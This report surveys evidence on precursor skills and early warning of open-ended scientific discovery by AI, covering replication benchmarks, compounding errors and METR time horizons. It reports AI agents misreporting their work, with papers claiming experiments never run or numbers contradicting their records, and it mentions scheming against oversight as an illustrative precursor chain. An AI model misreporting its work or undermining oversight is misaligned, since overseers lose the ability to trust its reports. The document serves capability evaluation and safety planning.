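# Precursor skills for open-ended scientific discovery by AI: the evidence on their order and on how much warning they give

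## What precursor skills, open-ended discovery and lead time mean

A precursor skill is a measurable ability that people expect an AI system to develop to a stated level before it develops a more consequential one, the target ability. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, took the idea from the event trees that nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold. They asked AI developers to report precursor skills as soon as they find them, before releasing a model. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a summary from Apollo Research, the AI safety group where Pistillo and Stix worked, adds that companies could use the same skills as tripwires for their safety commitments. For AI in science, the target is open-ended discovery, which means producing new knowledge that holds up to scrutiny, where the AI itself must judge the question, the method, the evidence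 and when to stop. The usual candidates for precursors are replicating published papers, proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and finishing long research tasks.

People want a warning because two kinds of research could advance faster than the safeguards around them. One is AI research itself, since a system that could do it unaided might help build its successors faster than people can test or secure them. OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its *Research acceleration* (2026) concedes that the company cannot assume safety work will keep pace. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). The other is science that is itself dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites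 a finding that language models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols, and it describes the science of evaluating such abilities as not fully mature. Safeguards take time to build, so a test that only confirms an ability already in use gives no lead time.

### The stages of a research project

A project begins with a question, and choosing one requires judging which answers would matter and whether the available means could settle it. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, lists kinds of poor questions that an AI system chose during development: questions whose answers followed from definitions, questions that used a new technology as decoration, and questions whose answers couldn't be checked against public facts. The next step is a hypothesis, a proposed answer specific enough to be wrong, which takes invention and a good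 knowledge of what others have tried. Designing the experiment then requires finding a case where the hypothesis and its rivals predict different results.

Execution is the engineering work of writing code, running instruments and keeping records. It makes up much of reproduction (rerunning a study from its own code and data) and replication (rebuilding the study and obtaining the result anew). Analysis means judging whether the data bear on the hypothesis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) points out that a statistical analysis can be mathematically correct and still answer the wrong question. The decision to stop, continue or start over comes last, and it requires a researcher to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment.

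Machines have long carried out the middle steps of this sequence. Adam, a robot that King and colleagues described in 2009, represented rival hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. It found new biology this way. But people had chosen the field and the kind of hypothesis Adam could represent, and nothing in its success suggested that a general machine scientist was close.

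Other papers divide the process differently. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts over sixty tasks of AI researchers into six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* crosses four stages with three roles: replicator, peer reviewer and discovery scientist. The Center has built its replication test first and left the discovery role for a later phase. This order makes sense because replication is closer to a checkable task, meaning one with a mechanical test of success such as a score, a program's output or a formal proof. It also risks what Epoch AI calls streetlighting, in which forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure.

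Most of what is hard to measure is research judgement, the ability to choose worthwhile questions, decide what evidence would settle them and abandon a failing approach. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, separates this judgement from initiative and execution, on the grounds that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgement.

### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

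Nearly all the evidence on these skills comes from agents, which are models acting over many steps with tools. An agent's scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and a weak result can come from the scaffold rather than the model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran two projects with Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. To check for a scaffold problem, they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures.

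A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and a solution counts only if it passes a checker for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then let the same pre-release version of Astra try repeatedly with larger budgets, and it solved five of the 68 at least once. These attempts cost over $220,000 in all, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Effort spent to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Because the same model can fall above or below a warning threshold depending on the budget, a threshold means little unless it comes with a stated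 budget.

### Three targets, from set problems to self-chosen questions

The least open-ended kind of discovery is a new result on a set problem whose answer can be checked. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers. Finding the proof was a huge task, but nobody had to judge whether the question was worth asking or what would count as an answer. Set problems also differ in what they demand. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that even the most impressive AI results in mathematics up to July 2026 applied known techniques, and treats the invention of new theory as a further step to watch for.

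With a more open target, people still pose the question, but no single metric can score the answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, collected 15 unpublished research directions from ten scientists, most of them at US national laboratories. One direction is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. An agent has to work out which experiment would answer that before it can run anything. No reference answer exists, so the scientists wrote conditions that a good follow-up paper must meet. None of 135 submissions from nine agents met them all. The agents could read the conditions beforehand, so part of the judgement about what evidence was needed had already been made for them. Kirgis and colleagues left more of that judgement to the agents. They gave them the central question of an unpublished paper and asked its authors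 to grade the result as they would a conference submission.

The most open-ended target is research in which the AI chose the question. Fujimura separates three decisions in such research, which are setting the area, choosing the specific question, and selecting which outputs to show. In well-known earlier demonstrations, people set the area and selected the outputs. Fujimura set the area in a sentence or two, let the agent write and choose among its own questions, and reported all five runs. Each run produced a finished paper, and AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard. Without human experts to judge whether the findings matter, this is thin evidence of discovery. In *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish carrying out the research process from contributing knowledge that is new and externally verifiable.

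Choosing the question is also a matter of degree. In one of Fujimura's development runs, the area was computer science and the machine's storage and running time were limited. Of the agent's 15 candidate questions, 7 concerned compression, storage, caching or deduplication. The agent seems to have drawn these topics from the limits it was working under.

Discovery is fully open-ended only when the AI chooses its own research question. Questions that people pose can still test every other part of the process. Openness also differs from importance. King grades autonomy in six levels, from ordinary computational tool to open-ended scientist, and insists on reporting capability separately, because a system confined to a predefined question may make an important discovery while a fully autonomous one produces trivial or incorrect work. The Riemann proof is at the closed end of the scale, though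 few results in mathematics are as important.

### Three claims about a precursor

Calling one skill a precursor of another can mean only that it came earlier. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, more than two decades before AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures with near-experimental accuracy in 2020, and nobody could have used the chess result to predict when that would happen.

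A stronger claim is that the precursor's score predicts the target. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this kind of claim on 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point. The target was induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The precursor was an internal component that draws on the previous word-piece. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly matched the order in which they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The component formed a median of 975 training steps before induction, about 15% of training. A rule based on the model's training error ranked the models equally well but gave a median notice of only 50 steps, so a measure can predict very well which model will acquire a skill first and still give almost no warning.

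The strongest claim about a precursor is that the target skill is impossible without it. Pistillo and Stix define precursory capabilities this way, as "but for" skills. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs locksmithing, which requires good hand-eye coordination, which in turn requires the ability to see or feel the vault. If the claim is true and the test measures the right skill, the precursor must come before the target, but the target may follow soon after, much later or never.

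Showing that a precursor skill is necessary requires removing it or finding cases where it could never form. Howe trained five networks with a single layer, too shallow for the induction mechanism, and none acquired induction. Howe also built an artificial language in which looking back one step was useful in itself. In ten runs where something else blocked induction, this precursor still formed, giving a false alarm each time. Requiring a second, behavioural signal at the same moment eliminated all ten false alarms. Howe limits these findings to small models and to abilities whose mechanism is already known, which do not include research judgement.

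### Misses, false alarms and lead time

A good precursor appears before the target ability, with few misses, a tolerable number of false alarms and enough lead time to act. A miss occurs when the target appears before the precursor has reached its threshold. A false alarm occurs when the precursor reaches its threshold but the target does not follow. Lead time is the time between the precursor reaching its threshold and the target appearing.

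An invented example shows how these conflict. A developer releases six models, A to F, at six-month intervals. The precursor score is the percentage of published studies that a model replicates. The target score is the percentage of its open-ended projects that outside experts accept as sound new knowledge. The developer considers a model to have the target ability if its target score is at least 20%.

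| Model (invented) | Month of release | Precursor score | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 42 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 38 | 2 |
| D | 18 | 55 | 4 |
| E | 24 | 68 | 9 |
| F | 30 | 81 | 24 |

Every model at or above the precursor threshold raises an alarm, and an alarm is false if the target does not appear within twelve months. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at 50. Model D raises the first alarm in month 18, Model F reaches the target in month 30, and the lead time is twelve months with no misses and no false alarms. Other thresholds give other results:

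| Threshold | Alarms before the target | False alarms | Misses | Lead time from first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | B, D, E | 1 (B) | 0 | 24 months |
| 50 | D, E | 0 | 0 | 12 months |
| 65 | E | 0 | 0 | 6 months |
| 85 | none | 0 | 1 | none |

Lowering the threshold to 40 doubles the notice, but it also leads to a year of unnecessary precautions after Model B. Model C's score of 38 midway through that year could tempt the developer to end them early. B's alarm counts as false only under the twelve-month limit; it would have been correct under a 24-month limit, so the developer has to set the limit beforehand. Raising the threshold to 65 shortens the notice by six months with no benefit in this series, though it would help if a model had scored 60 and the predicted capability had not followed. If the safeguards take nine months to build, an alarm from Model E comes too late, even though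 it counts as a successful warning. The time between tests also matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which sets its alert threshold to flag a dangerous level that a model may reach before the next round of testing.

A low alarm threshold can inflate lead time. In the example, a threshold of 10 gives the developer 30 months of notice, but the alarm is uninformative because every model triggers it, producing three false alarms. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a study of alarms for failures in a language model's output, guards against this by comparing each alarm with a random one that flags the same share of text. It also pairs lead time with the share of failures caught, because the median lead time leaves out missed failures. A test can also become useless through saturation, when models score too high for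 it to distinguish them.

With six models and one target event, there can be at most one miss, which is far too few to estimate a rate. Howe could train dozens of small models, including 33 designed never to develop the ability, but there is only one history of AI science to study.

A precursor should also hold across fields, but there is reason to doubt that a single threshold will. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as jagged, meaning expert at many hard tasks and poor at others that most people find simple. Howe fitted alarm thresholds on networks learning arithmetic and on networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, and neither set worked for the other task. A developer who had chosen a threshold of 50 by testing replications in psychology would have to set it again for chemistry, using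 the record of hits and misses in that field.

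## Arguments for and against a fixed order of research skills

A developer has better grounds for trusting a warning threshold in a new field if something explains the order in which skills appeared in the old one. The proposed explanations partly conflict. Some imply that component skills must come before discovery, while others imply that the order reflects how people built the tests, or that a machine could skip steps a human scientist needs.

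### Discovery depends on its component skills

An AI that can't do the component tasks of research presumably can't do research as a whole, and Pistillo and Stix build their proposal on this idea. They arrange precursory capabilities along a gradient, with causal links between them, that ends at a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Apollo Research describes the same arrangement as a spectrum from basic core capabilities to high-impact ones. Pistillo and Stix illustrate it with scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. An AI cannot reason about the need to undermine other people's oversight unless it can first reason that others are able to affect it. They present this sequence as an example, not a finding, and recommend that later versions connect the skills in a network. They also criticize companies' safety policies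 for listing capability levels with no necessary causal relation, which leaves it unclear whether reaching one level brings the next closer.

Applied to science, the dependence argument predicts that no system will make open-ended discoveries while failing a sound test of a component skill. The argument places each component skill before discovery, but it doesn't order the skills themselves, since an agent can propose a good hypothesis without being able to run the experiment, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues propose an order, from assistant to collaborator to scientist, using an educational scale of mental tasks that runs from remembering to creating. They assumed this progression when they designed their categories. The same model can fill any of these roles, depending on its tools and its freedom to act, so the scale describes roles rather than the order in which a model gains abilities.

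A sceptic could argue that discovery needs certain functions but not the specific skills being tested. The thief in Pistillo and Stix's example could use explosives instead of locksmithing. Similarly, science needs reliable results, but replication is a weak precursor because science doesn't strictly need the ability to rebuild someone else's study from an incomplete description of the methods. The more closely a test follows the way humans do a step, the weaker the case that discovery depends on passing it.

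### Small errors multiply across a project

The arithmetic of compounding errors gives some idea of timing, which dependence between skills does not. If a project has ten stages that must all succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently, an agent with a 90% success rate at each stage completes about 35% of projects (0.9^10). The table adds two cases in which the agent notices a failed stage and retries it once, with the same chance of success.

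| Success at each stage | Whole project, no retries | Agent notices half its failures | Agent notices all its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | 28% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 57% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99.9% |

Without retries, an agent whose stage scores rise from 50% to 80% will still rarely complete the whole project, but a rise from 90% to 99% takes it from failing most of the time to nearly always succeeding. Someone watching only the stage tests would therefore see a small improvement while the ability to do the whole project increased sharply. Stage tests are also least informative in that range. In 100 trials, an agent with 95% reliability fails about five times and one with 99% reliability about once, a difference that a few wrong entries in the answer key could hide.

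The rush is fast only relative to the stage scores and could still take years. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fitted METR's data well. Under this rule, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord calculated that if horizons doubled about every seven months, as METR had found, models would reach 80% reliability at a given task length about a year after they reached 50%, and 99% about four years after.

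Error recovery changes the prediction considerably. If the agent notices every failure, 80% success at each stage is enough to finish two projects in three. A developer who waited for stage scores in the high nineties would then be warned only after the agent had gained the ability. But noticing failures is the hard part, because an experiment with the wrong control group can produce tidy numbers, whereas a crashed program is obvious. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that newer models adapted to their mistakes far better than an older version of GPT-4 did, but still struggled in settings without clear feedback. Human participants in METR's tests did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but they managed over 20%. Ord suggested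 that people may be better at repairing earlier failures, or that the average may have combined people of different ability.

Mixing easy and hard tasks also complicates the AI results. Ord (2026) concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success rates plotted against task length cannot show this. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, a constant failure rate within every task can produce the same curve. Mixed difficulty also affects the ten-stage calculation. If half of all projects are easy, with 99% success at each stage, and half are hard, with 81%, the average stage score is still 90%, but the agent completes about 51% of the projects instead of 35%.

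Evaluators have used this kind of multiplication. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a 2024 test by Phuong and colleagues, who divided the task of implementing a paper into four milestones and ran each agent ten times from a prepared state at each milestone. Two early Gemini models failed every run, which gave an upper bound below one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone estimates can be too low. An agent working through a whole project may reach a milestone in a different state from the one the evaluators prepared.

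Zhao found an error in the other direction. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, computed chains of simple sums in which each result fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger drop at twice these lengths. This is a toy task, but it shows that a model can pass a test of a skill in isolation and then fail to use it in longer work. Multiplying separate stage scores can therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low.

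The arithmetic also depends on the stages improving together. With nine stages at 99% and one at 20%, the whole project succeeds about 18% of the time, and perfecting the nine strong stages would raise that only to 20%. Success on whole projects would then not jump after every stage looked nearly solved, because one stage would visibly lag behind. Whether whole projects soon became reliable would depend on how fast that stage improved.

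### Skills with cheap checks improve first

Research judgement is the skill most likely to lag, because it is hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers can run a great many attempts when a program can score them, as it can for working code, faster algorithms and formal proofs. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a research question was worth asking. Experts disagree, and the answer may take years to emerge. On this argument, execution should develop before judgement, even if judgement is not inherently harder.

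Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In the essay, which announces a non-profit research organisation called STABL, they take seriously both AI's power to transform society and the human and institutional bottlenecks that slow its effects. They want early warnings of AI automating its own research, but they note that most evaluations of this ability use tasks where success is easy to verify. If they are right about the gap, those evaluations will give warnings well before AI can automate its own research.

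Their evidence on the open-ended side comes largely from two projects run by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in which the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that proposed impressive directions and then dropped them because of poor or synthetic data. The agents' own AI reviews found many of the faults that the experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and did not recover from the errors. Two projects can show that a gap exists but not that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models.

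The unsuccessful papers that Lee and colleagues collected also point to a gap, but they complicate the explanation. An integrity check rejected 114 of the 135, usually because the paper claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. A program could easily catch many such contradictions. Developers could therefore have trained against some of the agents' weaknesses, but either hadn't tried or hadn't succeeded. This suggests that the order of skills depends on what developers choose to check as well as on what can be checked.

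That training choice is also the main reason to doubt that judgement must always develop late. Developers could pay experts to grade research decisions, or train one model to imitate those grades and use it to score another. Judgement might also improve as a by-product of training on tasks with checkable results. AI as Normal Technology treats it as an open question how quickly targeted training and better scaffolds could overcome the limitations. If the order comes from training, it can change when the training does, and a company might change its training privately.

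### One general ability behind every score

The skills may have no order of their own. If one general ability drives all the scores, models pass easy tests before hard ones, whatever the tests are about. In a common formula for this, each model has an ability *a*, each test has a difficulty *d*, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)), which is 50% when *a* = *d*.

Suppose ability rises by one unit every six months, a replication test has a difficulty of 2, and open-ended discovery has a difficulty of 5. Replication then reaches 50% eighteen months before discovery does. If the testers swap in harder papers with a difficulty of 6, replication reaches 50% six months after discovery. The order reverses even though only the choice of papers has changed. So if the common-factor argument is right, a report that models learned to replicate before they learned to design experiments may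 only reflect how hard the replications were.

A replication test could give useful warning of open-ended discovery even if replication plays no part in producing discovery, because the score could indicate general ability. The lead time would be the difference in difficulty between replication and discovery, divided by the rate of improvement. But nobody knows how difficult open-ended discovery is before a model achieves it, and a jump in the rate of improvement would shorten the notice even if the test stayed the same.

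The uneven ("jagged") abilities that Morris and colleagues describe count against a single factor, and a widening gap between checkable and open-ended work would also be hard to explain with one number. Scores on many tests can still rise and fall together, a pattern that later statistical studies examine, while the particular skills that discovery needs develop separately. For example, training aimed at a replication test would raise the replication score but leave general ability almost unchanged, producing a false alarm about discovery.

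### Search, speed and breadth can replace a skill

Human scientists choose their experiments carefully partly because they can run so few. A machine that can run thousands has less need to choose well. If each attempt has a 1% chance of solving a problem and the attempts are independent, 300 of them have about a 95% chance of producing at least one solution. Search systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use many scored attempts in this way. Wide reading might also make up for a missing skill, by letting a system find in one field a method that a specialist in another would have had to invent. If systems can compensate in these ways, skill tests will fail to warn of some discoveries, because the system responsible will still fail a test of some skill human discoverers rely on.

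Substitution can also make test results misleading. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), one team built simulated agents with known skills, and a second team tried to infer those skills from the agents' scores. The second team was right about three quarters of the time. It wrongly credited some agents with object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists, when they had passed by going to the place where they had last seen the reward. It also made the reverse error, concluding that one agent lacked object permanence altogether when the agent had it only in tasks with cups. In a warning system, the first error could cause a false alarm and the second a missed warning.

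Search works only when success is easy to recognise. At a 1% success rate, 300 attempts produce about three good results, which then have to be found among about 297 bad ones. The argument therefore applies mostly to set problems, where a proof checker or a score can pick out the winner. In open-ended research, somebody still has to judge the candidates. Search is also limited because attempts by the same model are far from independent, so an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended in all successes or all failures, against about 60% expected from independent runs.

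Even with a clear metric, more spending doesn't guarantee a discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to find a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. That result concerns one technique at one level of spending, and extra attempts did help GPT-6 Astra with the Erdős problems. Spending more seems to compensate for weaker skills when answers can be checked, but in open-ended research this remains mostly a possibility.

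### Observations that would separate the arguments

Researchers could compare compounding with feedback by giving an agent an expert's version of one stage at a time. If ten stages each succeed 90% of the time, perfecting any one of them raises the project's success rate only from 35% to 39%. If nine stages succeed 99% of the time and judgement succeeds only 20% of the time, using an expert's judgement raises the project's success rate from 18% to 91%. Researchers would also need to score the same task alone and within a longer project, as Zhao did with the sums, because otherwise a skill that weakens in long projects would look like a missing skill.

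Researchers could check for a common factor by writing easy and hard versions of each test and seeing whether the order of skills stays the same. If the order reverses whenever the difficulty changes, it is a product of the tests. A more direct experiment would be to train a model intensively on replication. If its choice of research questions improved too, that would favour a general ability, or at least transfer between skills. If only replication improved, that would support the feedback argument, as would a finding that models from different developers acquire skills in different orders, matching what each developer trained for.

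The dependence and compensation accounts differ on whether a system can make discoveries while lacking a component skill. Howe's approach is to block a precursor and see whether the target skill still appears. This is feasible in tiny networks, but nobody knows how to remove a frontier model's ability to design experiments while leaving everything else intact. The practical alternative is to look for discoveries by systems that fail a precursor test. Such a case would be evidence for compensation only if the testers gave the system the same tools and budget it had when it made the discovery, because otherwise the test might not have elicited a skill the system has. The testers would also need a record of what people contributed, because a system can seem to manage without the ability to choose a question when a person chose the question for it.

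## Benchmark records for replication, research engineering and long tasks

If models acquire research skills in a fixed order, the dates on which they mastered different tests should show it. Since 2024, researchers have published tests of reproduction, replication, research engineering and long software tasks. Nearly all of these tests set the goal in advance and score the result automatically, so they measure progress in execution but provide little evidence about research judgement.

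### Rerunning a published study

CORE-Bench, which Princeton researchers released in September 2024, tests whether an AI agent can use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results. The papers come from computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the right software, work out which commands to run and answer questions about the output. A program checks the answers, and the agent must get all of them right to pass a task. The test has no human score, but its creators included only papers whose code they knew would run. The best agent at release, which used GPT-4o, solved 21% of the hardest tasks.

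In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared it solved. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the benchmark's own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Kapoor then checked the failures by hand, found that the automatic grader had rejected valid answers, and raised the score to 95%. The same model could therefore appear to fail most reproductions or to complete nearly all of them, depending on the scaffold and the grading.

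### Rebuilding a study from less of its code

Replication is harder because some or all of the original code is missing. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoExperiment, a benchmark that moves from reproduction to replication in small steps. Kim, Wilf and colleagues took four machine-learning papers that other people had already replicated and deleted functions (self-contained blocks of code) from the published programs. The agent receives the paper without its numerical results, the remaining code and the commands that run the experiments. It must write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the numbers. It passes only if every number falls within 5% of what the original code produces. This benchmark also has no human score.

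With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks, the best of four models. With two missing it passed 9.6%, and with five missing most models passed almost none. If errors on each function were independent, the pass rate with two missing would be the square of the rate with one missing, or 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7% for GPT-4o-mini. Both models did worse than this, with GPT-4o-mini passing 2.1%. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, because a paper with many functions supplies far more pairs of functions to remove. Removing a second function also increases the number of experiments that must all come out right.

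Removing more code made the tasks harder and also changed the skill they tested. GPT-4o did fairly well on single missing functions without seeing the paper, presumably by working from the surrounding code. When more code was missing, it needed the written description more. A one-function score therefore mostly measures programming, and the ability to turn a description of a method into a working experiment only starts to matter in the tasks with more code removed.

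AutoExperiment gives the cleanest evidence that reproduction comes before replication, because it removes increasing amounts of code while keeping the source papers and scoring the same. But the design nearly guarantees that order, since an agent that can rebuild five functions can almost always rebuild one of them. The number of months between the two abilities would be more useful for a warning system, but Kim and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and early 2025.

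In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, an agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference, but none of the authors' code, and must write a program that reproduces the paper's main results. The papers' authors helped to break the work into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model judges whether the submission meets each one. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21% on average. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41% in the best of three attempts after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%. These models are now several generations old, so the comparison is only a baseline. Submissions earn partial credit for code that never produces the right result, so even a score of 41% could come from a failed replication.

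ReplicatorBench, which the Center for Open Science introduced in June 2026, tests whether an agent can judge if the original finding was true, which neither of the previous tests does. It uses claims from the social and behavioural sciences, including some that failed when people tried to replicate them, so an agent that always confirms the original will get those wrong. The agent finds the information it needs, registers a plan, runs the analysis and judges whether the result supports the claim. The score covers its reasoning and how closely it followed the plan, as well as its answer. This is closer to research judgement than matching a known number, although people still choose the claims. The benchmark is too new to have the history of scores needed to place it in the order of precursor skills.

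### Engineering against a score

MLE-bench, released by OpenAI in October 2024, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The agent receives each competition's description and data and submits predictions, which are compared with the original human leaderboard. The main score is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 17%. In January 2026 the developers of an agent called ML-Master 2.0 reported 56%.

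METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, has seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a program run faster. The agent starts with a working but weak solution and can check its improvements with the scoring program as it works. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When people and agents each had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. At eight hours the people were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

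Whether AI had passed the human baseline in 2024 therefore depended on the time allowed. The agents wrote and tested code quickly, but people made better use of extra time. METR calls these problems open-ended because many approaches can raise the score, though each problem has a fixed question and measure of success.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Tests of separate skills saturate quickly and share no common scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed using the time a task takes people as that scale. They combined 170 tasks from three collections: 66 single steps that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 software and reasoning tasks that take from a minute to about 30 hours, and the seven RE-Bench problems. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input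 files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a financial testing program run 30 times faster. The agent receives written instructions and starting files, and a program scores the result.

The first step in the estimate is to time skilled people on the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of two hours and eight hours give four hours. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on expert estimates. METR then runs the agent on every task, six times in the current procedure, and records its success rate. It fits a curve to these rates that falls as human time rises. The curve can be written as

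*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *b* sets how steeply success falls, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* = *h*.

Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.86. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 seconds or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

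METR publishes its estimates on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also corrects several common misreadings of them. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster. An agent with that horizon succeeds on about 50% of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a new hire or outside contractor, who has to learn the project from scratch. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it.

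### How fast the horizon has grown

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's figures of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes. One of the method's developers discusses this result in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). By February 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

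Growth had clearly sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a more recent figure of four months. The rise from 50 minutes to 12 hours in about a year would imply three months, but the 12-hour figure is very uncertain. The bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, would imply about four and a half months.

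Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar speed-up in three of four measures, including METR's. It coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it. This pattern fits the argument that skills improve first where results are easy to check.

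To test whether the trend depends on METR's method, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it while allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, a developer could therefore trust the trend and still be wrong by about five months about when a model crossed a given horizon. ErnestScribbler also warns that METR may have used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could alter the trend.

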